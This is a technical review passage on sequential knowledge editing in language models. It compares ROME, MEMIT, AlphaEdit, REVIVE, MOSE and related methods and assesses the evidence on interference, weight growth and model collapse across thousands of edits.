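Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) checked for this pattern in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. They applied up to 250 edits in random order, teaching models to name things the models had failed to recognize in photographs, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. After all the edits, they tested Qwen3-VL 4B on the earliest and latest quarters of them.

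| Method | Correct, earliest quarter | Correct, latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the link between image encoder and language model | 8.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 19.2% | 54.4% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 16.8% | 56.8% |
| WISE, text-based routing | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| WISE, image-based routing | 29.6% | 31.2% |

The three methods that train the model's own weights lost early edits much more than late ones. Nikandrou and colleagues attribute this loss to interference among the accumulated edits. WISE, which edits a copy of some weights and routes each input through either the copy or the originals, did badly on early and late edits alike.

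This only weakly supports Hu and colleagues' formula. The study did not test ROME or MEMIT, and nearly any theory of forgetting predicts that older information fades first. Two of the rows also fit poorly with the same paper's finding that average scores for last-layer fine-tuning and DPO fell to nearly zero at 250 edits. The result for the link between the image encoder and the language model does not have that problem, but the latest quarter of edits still scored only 53.6 percent, compared with 98.5 percent for single edits. Much of the damage therefore happens within a few dozen edits or affects the model's ability to take in new ones.

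In an experiment by Duan and colleagues, a second MEMIT edit about the same subject often made the first one fail. This is closer evidence, but only for keys that nearly coincide. Nobody seems to have published a table like the one above for a long series of ROME edits on unrelated subjects, though it would be easy to produce.

### A shared edit core

Whether leaks add up or cancel depends on how similarly successive edits change the weights. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in BLIP2-OPT, a model that captions images and answers questions about them. For each pair of edits in a series of ten, they compared how many of the most strongly changed weights the two edits had in common and computed the cosine between their weight changes.

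The early edits changed different weights, but later ones kept changing the same small group, which Li and colleagues call an "edit core". The cosine similarities between edits were mostly positive and rose toward the end of the sequence, so the edits were pushing these weights in the same direction. Overlap and cosine similarity both declined slowly with the distance between two edits. As edits accumulated, the model became less accurate on earlier ones.

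If the same held for ROME, growth would be closer to linear than to the square root. But the study used MEND, which trains a network to turn the gradient for a correction into a weight change. Nikandrou and colleagues left MEND out of their sequential tests because its network learns from the model's original weights, and earlier research had found its output unreliable once those weights change. The edit core could therefore be a sign that MEND was failing. ROME computes the direction of each change from the subject's key, so there is no obvious reason for its changes to repeat the same direction. Ten edits are also very few to infer a trend from.

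### From stable to collapsed in 2,000 edits

Over longer sequences of edits, models degrade slowly at first and then quickly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* distinguished these two phases in 2024, using older models. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked them in Llama 3 8B by making 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Through the early rounds, the model retained the new answers and did as well as before on GLUE, a set of general language tests. Both retention and GLUE performance declined quickly after round 10 and had almost disappeared by round 20.

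A model can collapse suddenly even when the effects of edits build up steadily. It keeps giving an answer until the accumulated shift exceeds that answer's lead over the alternatives. If many answers have similar leads, nearly all of them will stay the same for a long time, and then most will change within a few rounds of editing.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific explanation based on the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple maps:

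$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T .$$

Each map in the matrix's singular value decomposition takes the part of the input that lies along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The directions $v_i$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The maps with the largest singular values dominate the matrix. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's general abilities depend on these maps and that repeated edits damage these maps.

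They offer three pieces of evidence. Keeping only the largest maps, which account for 5 percent of the sum of all singular values, preserved about 62.6 percent of the model's original performance on GLUE tasks. Random noise did far more harm in the dominant input directions than the same amount did in the weakest ones. Over the 2,000 edits, the dominant directions of the edited matrix rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

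The way Zhang and colleagues grouped the directions makes their noise experiment harder to interpret. They divided the directions into ten groups with equal sums of singular values, so the dominant groups contain fewer directions. They then added the same total amount of noise to each group, which put more noise on each dominant direction. A comparison with equal numbers of directions would be fairer.

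The timing also raises doubts about whether changes to the dominant parts of the edited matrices caused the decline in performance. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, but the overall similarity between these parts and those of the original matrices stayed high until about round 15. Individual directions turned more gradually, so some damage may have come earlier.

A simpler explanation is that the dominant directions turn because the accumulated edits become larger than the original weights. Suppose the original matrix multiplies three inputs by 2, 1 and 0, and an edit raises the 0 to 3. The dominant direction moves from the first input to the third, a turn of 90 degrees, although the matrix treats the first two inputs exactly as before. The measurements would therefore look the same whether the edits had destroyed the original maps or only become larger than them.

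### Protecting the dominant directions

A better test of the explanation is whether protecting these directions helps. REVIVE, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, filters the weight changes that another editor produces. It selects the $k$ largest maps of the original matrix, enough to reach a set share of the total, and collects their directions in the matrices $U_k$ and $V_k$. It then removes every part of the change $\Delta$ that responds to a dominant input direction or adds to a dominant output direction:

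$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = (I - U_k U_k^T)\,\Delta\,(I - V_k V_k^T).$$

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 10,000 edits in 100 rounds of 100. On zsRE, they measured the model's accuracy on unrelated facts. On CounterFact, they counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, and a neighboring subject as unaffected if its true answer was still more probable than the new one.

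| | CounterFact, new answer | CounterFact, paraphrase | CounterFact, neighboring subjects | zsRE, new answer | zsRE, unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 | 35.7 | 31.8 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| MEMIT | 54.0 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
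| MEMIT with REVIVE | 97.6 | 87.8 | 66.5 | 88.9 | 27.9 |

The CounterFact test compares only two answers, so plain MEMIT's scores are close to what a broken model would get by chance. The zsRE scores show that both models had stopped working. With REVIVE, both models kept nearly all their edits. The tested editors, when combined with REVIVE, also preserved an average of 86 percent of Llama 3's performance on GLUE, which plain MEMIT had reduced to almost nothing after 3,000 edits. Zhang and colleagues then made 20,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3, where adding REVIVE raised the original methods' success rate by an average of 75 percent in relative terms.

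The column for neighboring subjects is the most informative about superposition. REVIVE prevented the collapse, but the score for the true answer on neighboring subjects still fell from 89.7 to 62.2 percent in Llama 3 and from 83.5 to 66.5 percent in GPT-J. Accuracy on random zsRE facts did not fall. This is roughly what one would expect if edits mainly affect facts with similar keys. A method can therefore prevent the whole model from collapsing without eliminating interference between related facts, so the two problems are at least partly separate.

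The developers' explanation for why REVIVE works is less certain. The results barely changed over a wide range of values for $k$, which is convenient but makes it harder to tell which directions need protection. The filter also makes each change smaller, which might itself explain some of the benefit. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions would help separate this effect from that of protecting specific directions.

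### The same number of edits in one batch

The strongest reason to doubt that superposition alone explains the collapse is that 10,000 edits did far less damage when made all at once than when made in rounds. In the MEMIT paper, GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed after 10,000 zsRE edits in a single batch. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to make 10,000 zsRE edits to the same model in rounds of 100, accuracy fell from 27.0 to 0.2 percent.

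The two experiments come from different papers and may differ in their settings and the facts they used. But both used the same model, so its keys should have overlapped about as much before editing began. If overlap were enough to cause collapse, the model should also have collapsed after the single batch.

When edits are made in rounds, MEMIT accounts for overlap among the new facts in each batch but, in its basic form, not for overlap with facts from earlier rounds. It also searches for the new values on a model that earlier rounds have already changed, and each round adds another change to the weights, with no limit on the total. Overlap may be necessary for these effects to do harm, since there would be no leaks without it, but Hu and colleagues' measurements don't support their stronger claim that it is the fundamental reason for the failure.

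### Growing weights

Several researchers have blamed the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Gupta and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, which found that weight matrices grow abnormally during sequential editing. Zhang and colleagues also measured extreme growth in layer 3 of GPT-J. Two measures of a matrix's size are the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

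| MEMIT edits | L1 norm | L2 norm | L2 norm with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 688,000 | 106 | 106 |
| 2,000 | 1,370,000 | 5,590 | 154 |
| 4,000 | 1,750,000 | 8,650 | 156 |
| 6,000 | 2,290,000 | 13,012 | 159 |
| 8,000 | 2,510,000 | 13,872 | 161 |
| 10,000 | 3,920,000 | 20,947 | 163 |

The L2 norm grew almost 200-fold. From 2,000 to 10,000 edits it rose by a factor of 3.7, between the 2.2 expected from square-root growth and the 5 expected from linear growth. But most of the relative increase happened during the first 2,000 edits, and the table has no measurements from that period.

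The L1 norm grew much less, by a factor of 5.7, so the growth must have been very uneven. The squared ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm roughly counts the weights that make up most of a matrix's total magnitude, because a matrix with $m$ nonzero weights of equal size has an L1 norm $\sqrt{m}$ times its L2 norm. The original matrix has about 67 million weights, and this count falls from 42 million before editing to about 35,000 after 10,000 edits, or 0.05 percent of the matrix. MEMIT seems to concentrate its changes in a few weights, as MEND did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. This concentration makes an edit core in text models more plausible, though two norms aren't enough to tell whether successive edits changed the same weights in the same direction.

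Very large weights could break a model even if its stored facts barely overlapped. Before each layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If one layer adds a vector hundreds of times longer than usual, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream until later layers can hardly detect it. This would damage grammar and reasoning as well as facts, so it fits the loss of general abilities better than a slow drift of individual values does.

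A leak is the product of $p$ and the size of the edit, so overlap and size can both contribute. It is still unclear which of them changes as edits accumulate. Hu and colleagues measured $p$ only in unedited models. The norms show that size can grow enormously, and REVIVE's success is consistent with this, since it kept the L2 norm at 163. But REVIVE also restricts the direction of the changes, so its success can't show that size alone is responsible. An experiment could limit the size of each change without restricting its direction, and measure $p$ again every few hundred edits.

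### Earlier edits missing from the covariance

ROME estimates the matrix $C$ only once, and Hu and colleagues also keep it fixed in their derivation. The keys of earlier edits are therefore never added to $C$, so a new edit protects them only to the extent that they resemble the keys of ordinary text.

The obvious remedy is to add each edited key to $C$. If $k_e$ is the key of an earlier edit and $w$ is the weight it receives, the part of the new edit that responds to $k_e$ becomes

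$$k_i^T (C + w\,k_e k_e^T)^{-1} k_e = \frac{k_i^T C^{-1} k_e}{1 + w\,h_e}, \qquad h_e = k_e^T C^{-1} k_e .$$

The leak to the earlier edit is divided by $1 + w h_e$, apart from a small change in the denominator of $p$. With 100,000 sampled keys of 16,384 dimensions, the average $h_e$ is about 0.16, so adding an average key once would reduce the leak by only 14 percent. To cut the leak to a tenth, the key would have to be counted about 55 times. Keys of distinctive names have a higher $h_e$ and need less weight.

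Neglecting earlier edits is therefore a flaw that an editor can correct. Li and colleagues do something similar in their editor, which keeps a running record of the directions that past edits have used and makes smaller changes along them. But in a crowded layer, keeping a leak away from earlier edits shifts it onto something else stored there.

Guo, Mao and Guo varied how they computed the covariance matrix used for whitening in LLaDA 8B. Without whitening, 83.4 percent of unrelated prompts kept their most likely continuation after editing. This rose to 88.0 percent with a matrix based on ordinary text and to 89.9 percent with one based on partly masked text, the kind this model normally processes. Better statistics helped, but these differences are modest compared with the drop expected if the model had collapsed.

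### Single edits that wreck a model

A model can also collapse after a single edit, without any accumulation. In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported that one ROME edit can destroy a model if the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. To check this, Benz and colleagues used ROME to change three facts in GPT-2 XL, each in a fresh copy of the model.

In three example edits, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose sharply only when the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. When Benz and colleagues changed the answer to "China is located on the continent of" to "Antarctica", perplexity rose 50-fold. Changing the answer to "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" to "Australia" left perplexity almost unchanged. That prompt also starts with its subject, but the name has more than one token. Changing the answer to "The capital of Germany is" to "Paris" was harmless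 too, and there the subject is a single token in the middle of the prompt.

The immediate cause is division by a very small number. ROME divides each weight change by $k^T C^{-1} k$. For the China edit, this denominator was three orders of magnitude below its normal range, and the weight change was too large by about the same factor. If the key had been too short, the change should have been only about 30 times too large, because the key also appears in the numerator. A 1,000-fold increase would make sense if the software had used different versions of the key in the numerator and the denominator. The collapse would then be a fault in the implementation, not a consequence of how models store facts.

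In a long experiment, one such edit could look like catastrophic forgetting. If one edit in a thousand is destructive, the chance of at least one in 1,000 edits is 63 percent. Older ROME results may therefore overstate the damage from accumulation. The same fault cannot explain the MEMIT results, because for a single fact MEMIT's formula divides by $1 + k^T C_0^{-1} k$, which is never less than one.

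### A computable limit on edits

If damage accumulates predictably, it may be possible to calculate in advance how many edits a model can take. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis on impossibility results for AI systems, claims such a limit. It presents an "editing budget" and a theorem on the trade-off between the locality of edits and their generalization, and it measures how many of 5,000 trivia facts Llama 2 7B retains as edits accumulate. The proof and its assumptions about the size and direction of successive edits should be checked independently before anyone relies on this budget.

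For GPT-J, the estimated number of edits a fact survives depends heavily on how the leaks from those edits align. Suppose each edit leaks 1/128 of its size into the fact, and the fact is lost once it has moved by half the size of an edit. If the leaks point in unrelated directions, this takes about 4,100 edits. It takes about 590 if the average cosine between leaks is 0.01, and 64 if the leaks are fully aligned. No published measurement of ROME or MEMIT is precise enough to determine which case is closest to what happens in practice.

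A layer of GPT-J has 16,384 key dimensions, which limits how many arbitrary values its matrix can return exactly. But this number doesn't determine how many edits the layer can hold, because Nichani and colleagues showed that a model can recall far more facts than that.

The number of edits a model can tolerate also depends on the editing method. Llama 3 lost its general abilities within 3,000 edits under plain MEMIT, but kept most of them through 10,000 when REVIVE filtered the changes. A limit computed only from the model's dimensions would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't explain this difference.

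## Editing methods that try to avoid the overlap

If overlap between keys causes the damage from editing, an editor that avoids the overlap should do less damage. Several methods test this. AlphaEdit confines each weight change to directions that ordinary text barely uses, feature-level editing tries to find units that facts don't share, and GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged. These methods mostly do better than the ones they replace, but they also differ from them in other ways, so an improvement doesn't always show that overlap caused the damage.

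### Restricting an edit to unused directions

Suppose that none of the keys an editor wants to protect has any component along a certain direction. A weight change that responds only to that direction will leave the values for all those keys as they were, however large the change is. *AlphaEdit* (2024) turns this idea into an editing method with three steps:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix $C$ of the keys to be preserved from a large sample of ordinary text, as ROME and MEMIT do.
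2. Split $C$ into eigenvectors, which are orthogonal directions, and eigenvalues, which measure how far the keys extend along each direction. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix $U_0$. The matrix $P = U_0U_0^T$ then removes everything from a key except its part along these directions.
3. Find the new values much as MEMIT does, and solve for a weight change of the form $\Delta P$, which can respond only to the directions that step 2 kept.

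The directions in which the keys have no component are called the null space of the keys. This differs from the null space of the down-projection matrix, which Makelov and colleagues studied and which contains the directions that the matrix maps to zero.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write the last step as

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_e \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 ,$$

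where $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values and $K_e$ contains the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second penalizes changes to facts edited in earlier rounds, and the third keeps the weight change small. AlphaEdit therefore adds the earlier edits that ROME leaves out of its covariance matrix. It also limits the size of each change, so it differs from ROME in more than the projection.

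### Why a crowded space has nearly empty directions

Superposition seems to imply that a layer has no unused directions, because a layer that stores more facts than it has dimensions needs all of them. This is probably true if "unused" means that no key has any component along the direction. Editors typically sample 100,000 keys, far more than the 14,336 dimensions of a key in Llama 3 8B, so each direction will usually overlap at least slightly with many of them.

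The keys aren't spread evenly across all directions. A few directions that reflect common properties of text can account for most of the variation, while the keys have only small components along many others. This is compatible with superposition, which requires more features than dimensions but doesn't require the features to fill the space evenly.

A direction can also have a small eigenvalue because few tokens use it, even if those tokens use it strongly. If $C$ is an average over all sampled tokens, a subject that appears once in 10,000 tokens adds only a ten-thousandth of its squared component to the eigenvalue. If no other key used that direction, the subject's key could extend almost 10 units along it and the eigenvalue would still be below 0.01. A subject missing from the sample adds nothing. Superposition is supposed to pack rare subjects together, and their directions can fall below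 the cutoff and be treated as empty.

The cutoff also weakens the guarantee for the sampled keys. With a cutoff of $\tau$, the average squared shift in their values satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta P k \rVert^2 \leq \tau\, \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 .$$

The shift is guaranteed to be zero only if $\tau$ is zero. Otherwise the limit on the shift rises with the size of the accumulated weight change, so the protection weakens as edits add up.

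### How the projection compares with ROME

For a single edit with no earlier ones, AlphaEdit's formula reduces to

$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,(Pk_i)^T}{\lVert Pk_i \rVert^2 + \beta},$$

where $r$ is the wanted change in the value for key $k_i$. If the key had no component in the null space, $Pk_i$ would be zero and the edit would do nothing. Edits can succeed only because the names of their subjects extend into the directions that the method treats as empty. Other names may do so as well, and nothing in the projection protects them.

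In this example, keys have three uncorrelated entries whose average squares are 4, 1 and 0.005, and only the third direction falls below the cutoff. The edited key is $(2, 1, 0.5)$, and the calculation leaves out the size penalty. The table shows what share of the edit reaches two other keys under each method.

| | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key $(2, 0.9, 0)$ | 0.04 | 0 |
| Rare key $(0, 1, 0.4)$ | 0.79 | 0.80 |
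| Average squared shift over all keys, as a share of $\lVert r \rVert^2$ | 0.0192 | 0.0200 |

The two methods do nearly the same thing here because ROME multiplies the key by $C^{-1}$, which already makes the edit respond mostly to directions with small eigenvalues. ROME's average shift is slightly lower because no exact edit of the same matrix can disturb the sampled keys less in total.

The projection spares ordinary text completely, but a rare key that shares the third direction still moves about as much as before. Without the projection, a 4 percent leak into ordinary text hardly matters after one edit but could matter a great deal after thousands. AlphaEdit should therefore protect a model's general abilities better than its knowledge of subjects similar to the edited ones.

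### What happens to neighboring subjects

Results at 2,000 edits fit this expectation. Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit's published code in batches of 100 edits. They confirmed the original scores for editing success, paraphrases and neighboring subjects in three models, and also tested newer models. The table shows percent accuracy before and after editing, with separate runs for the two datasets.

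| Model | New answer, CounterFact | Neighboring subjects, CounterFact | Unrelated facts, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 → 99.5 | 78.1 → 66.1 | 25.0 → 26.0 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 → 99.8 | 83.4 → 75.7 | 27.5 → 28.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 → 99.3 | 89.5 → 69.0 | 31.9 → 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 → 97.5 | 87.1 → 66.5 | 28.2 → 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.7 → 99.8 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 37.2 → 46.3 |

Nearly all the edits worked and accuracy on unrelated facts did not fall, but scores on neighboring subjects fell by 4 to 21 points. REVIVE, which protects the dominant directions of the weights instead of the keys, produced a similar pattern. The two methods prevent collapse in different ways, but both leave damage where keys should be most alike. This is good evidence that overlap causes this part of the damage. The overlap may not come from superposition, however, because neighboring subjects in CounterFact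 share a property by design. The two datasets also use different scoring rules, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared directly.

AlphaEdit failed on two other models, for reasons that probably have little to do with overlap. In Phi-3, the new answer was more likely than the original one in 46 percent of cases before any edit and 49 percent afterward. An unedited model should rarely give a false answer the higher probability, so the test was probably not measuring Phi-3's factual knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, 45 percent of the CounterFact edits succeeded, and accuracy on edited zsRE facts fell from 10.9 to 0.4 percent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalization step that Gemma 2 applies after each MLP layer. This step rescales the layer's output, whereas the formula assumes that the output enters the residual stream unchanged.

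### From 2,000 to 10,000 edits

AlphaEdit's own tests of general ability stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan tested up to 10,000 edits and found large declines. The table gives the share of CounterFact edits for which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The dimensions of the key vectors come from the models' published designs.

| Model | Key dimensions | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
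|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but their results at that point are hard to believe. All four models score about 49 percent, roughly what guessing between two answers would give, and GPT-J then recovers almost completely after another 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that the recovery could be an evaluation error, and I expect the error is in the low score at 5,000 edits.

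In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, another group (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaEdit to 5,000 CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B, in 500 batches of ten, and 82 percent of the edits survived. This also suggests that the null space was not full at 5,000 edits, since a full one should have caused problems here too, although their batches were smaller and their scoring may differ.

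Without the doubtful column, results at 10,000 edits improve with key width. The two models with fewer than 10,000 key dimensions are at chance, Llama 3 8B is in between, and GPT-J, which has the widest keys, keeps nearly everything. A shortage of space would produce this pattern, but the four models also differ in many other ways, and a fact can survive without its exact value. Testing GPT-2 XL after every 500 edits would show whether it fails near 6,400, the width of its keys.

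General abilities also declined in the long runs, most clearly in Llama 3 8B, which started with the highest scores. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, its score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J declined more gradually and partly recovered.

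### Good scores and incoherent text

Making many edits is of little use if the edited model can no longer produce usable sentences. Such a model can still pass the CounterFact test, because the test only compares two answers.

AlphaEdit's original evaluation also included a consistency score, which compares the model's text about the subject with reference text for the new answer. For Llama 3 8B, the published score was 32.4, but Suresh and Hariharan got 3.4 and found that the generated text was incoherent. The unedited model scored only 3.6 with the same code, so editing could not fully explain the low score. They traced part of the problem to the function that generates text for several prompts at once, which may mishandle prompts of different lengths.

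Replacing that function brought the unedited model close to its published score. The edited models still wrote incoherent text, even though their scores for new answers, paraphrases and neighboring subjects matched the original paper. Either the code has another fault or the edits damage the models' writing in a way those scores don't measure. Until someone finds out which, a claim that a model has absorbed thousands of edits should include evidence from text it generates freely, as well as comparisons between two answers.

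### Updating the protected directions

AlphaEdit computes its null space once, before the first edit. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LangEdit, a method for edits in several languages that recomputes the null space after every batch. LangEdit adds the keys of the latest edits to the covariance matrix and then finds the nearly empty directions again. Because this builds earlier edits into the projection, LangEdit needs no separate penalty for them.

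If interference from earlier edits were the main remaining problem, this should help a lot. Sun and colleagues made 2,400 edits in six languages, in batches of 100. The table gives the accuracy on edited facts, in percent.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1.5 | 1.4 | 48.3 |
| RECT | 2.9 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 93.5 | 83.6 |
| LangEdit | 82.5 | 93.9 | 84.3 |

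AlphaEdit has much higher editing accuracy than MEMIT, while LangEdit improves on AlphaEdit by at most 2.2 points. LangEdit made more difference to general ability in Llama 3, which averaged 66.2 on four multilingual language tasks after editing with LangEdit, compared with 60.6 with AlphaEdit and 69.3 before editing. AlphaEdit already penalizes changes to earlier edits, which may explain why a better null space adds so little to editing accuracy.

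RECT keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights. It does not measure or try to avoid overlap between keys, yet it raised accuracy from 1.4 to 80.0 percent in Qwen2.5. Much of MEMIT's failure in that model must therefore come from how it changes the weights, not from an overlap that only a projection could avoid. In Llama 3, however, RECT hardly helped.

Sun and colleagues also compared models edited in all six languages with models edited in only one. With AlphaEdit, the six-language models scored 3.2 to 15.2 points lower on the language tasks. LangEdit reduced this gap to between 0.2 and 9.3 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to interference between languages, but the six-language models received 2,400 edits and the single-language models 400, so the number of edits could also explain it. A fair comparison would give a single-language model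 2,400 edits.

### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

Xu and colleagues blame the damage on numerical instability. ROME and MEMIT add one change after another to the same matrix, which increases its norm and its condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix $R$ instead:

$$W' = RW, \qquad R^TR = I .$$

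MOSE multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which preserves the lengths of vectors, so the norm and condition number of $W$ stay the same however many edits follow. To find $R$, MOSE minimizes the squared error over the old outputs and the new values together, much as MEMIT does. This standard problem has an exact solution. If $A$ contains the current outputs and $B$ the target outputs, then $R = UV^T$, where $BA^T = U\Sigma V^T$ is the singular value decomposition.

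They compared MOSE with AlphaEdit after 4,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time.

| Method | Model | New answer | Paraphrase | Unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| MOSE | Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| MOSE | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

ROME and MEMIT scored zero on every measure in both models. Xu and colleagues also report that MOSE preserved 95.7 percent of the models' general abilities.

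This counts against the view that key overlap is the main problem, because MOSE doesn't reduce it. The change in the value for a key $k$ is $(R - I)Wk$, which depends on the layer's output $Wk$. Two facts therefore interfere when their outputs are similar, even if their keys are orthogonal. The outputs of a Llama 3 8B layer have 4,096 dimensions, compared with 14,336 for its keys, so there is less room for them to be distinct. If crowding were the deciding factor, MOSE should do worse than AlphaEdit.

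A rotation is also a very restricted edit. It cannot change the length of a value or the angle between two values. If two facts start with the same output, MOSE has to give them the same new one. Scores close to 1 after 4,000 such edits are surprising, and another group should reproduce them before anyone relies heavily on them.

Numerical stability also cannot fully explain MOSE's success. To illustrate their argument, Xu and colleagues multiplied a weight matrix by a series of random orthogonal matrices and showed that its norm and condition number stayed constant. But random rotations would scramble every value the layer returns. A matrix can lose all its knowledge while its norm and condition number stay the same, so MOSE's success must also depend on the part of its objective that preserves the old outputs.

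MOSE picks a layer for each fact, based on how strongly the layer responds to the prompt and how large a change it would need, and also edits the two adjacent layers. In Llama 3 8B, the full method did best, followed by a version that edited only the selected layer, and then one that always edited ROME's usual layer. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge is distributed across layers. It also means that part of MOSE's lead over AlphaEdit may come from where it edits rather than from rotation.

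Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because the same method can score very differently in different papers. Xu and colleagues reported that PRUNE, which limits the condition number of the edited matrix, kept 79 percent of 4,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B. In a multilingual test of the same model, Sun and colleagues reported that PRUNE got 0.4 percent of 2,400 edited facts right. The datasets and batch sizes differed, but the gap is still surprisingly large.

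### Editing features instead of neurons

Another approach accepts that facts share neurons and looks for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden vector $h$ as a longer list of features, most of them zero:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, and a second matrix turns the list back into an approximation of $h$. Training rewards an accurate approximation that uses few active features.

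The three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example show why this can work. They share two neurons, so the neurons alone don't identify them. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction and sets negative results to zero. It returns $(1, 0, 0)$ for $k_1$ alone and $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ for $k_1 + k_2$. The nonzero entries identify the active directions in both cases, although their strengths are wrong in the second. The encoder would fail on $k_1 + k_2 + k_3$, because the three directions add up to zero. Separation therefore depends on the same sparsity that makes superposition possible.

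*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared such features with neurons in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, zeroing the units that responded most strongly to a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 45 percent for neurons, 73 percent for features of the MLP's hidden vector, and 85 percent for features of the residual stream after the MLP. The last figure is weak evidence of what one layer stores, because the residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers have added.

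They then tested whether features respond to fewer kinds of facts than neurons do. They chose features and neurons associated with five relations and varied the share of those relations in a set of 2,591 facts. The features were almost inactive when the set contained none of the five relations and became more active as the share grew, while the neurons were active throughout. This shows that features separate relations better than neurons do, but not that they separate two facts with the same relation. An editor needs that separation to change one person's birthplace without changing another's.

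The most relevant test erased facts from the weights. Chen and colleagues trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, each with six wordings. They removed facts either by deleting the weights of selected neurons or with FeatureErase, which traces each selected feature back to the neurons it involves most and deletes particular weights. Results for the smaller model were:

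| | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fact no longer given, original wording | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Fact no longer given, other wordings | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 0.60 | 0.19 |

Perplexity also changed only about a third as much with features. The result for other wordings is the most impressive, because the same group had earlier found that the neurons for a fact vary with the question's wording.

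Selecting features thus avoids many of the side effects of selecting neurons. But FeatureErase also deletes individual weights where the neuron method deletes whole columns, so part of the gain may come from making smaller deletions. A score of 0.60 on unrelated questions is also still poor. The model has no separate weights for each feature, so an editor has to translate a feature back into neurons that other features also use. Chen and colleagues call their translation suboptimal, and it can erase facts but not replace them.

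### Keeping edits outside the original weights

An editor can also avoid the problem by not changing the original weights. GRACE stores each edit in a codebook attached to one layer. Each entry contains a hidden vector that serves as the key, a replacement vector, and a radius. If the hidden vector for a new prompt falls within the radius of a stored key, GRACE substitutes the replacement. Otherwise the model produces the same output as before the edits.

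Overlap then becomes a problem of recognizing which prompts an edit applies to. If the radius is small, GRACE misses paraphrases whose hidden vectors are too far from the stored key, while a large radius makes it also respond to prompts about other subjects. Measurements by Yan and colleagues suggest that choosing the radius can be difficult, because rewording a subject's name can change its key a great deal. They measured MLP keys and GRACE may compare other vectors, so their results may not carry over exactly. An edit to a weight matrix has an advantage here because it still responds in part when the key has shifted, and a partial response is often sufficient.

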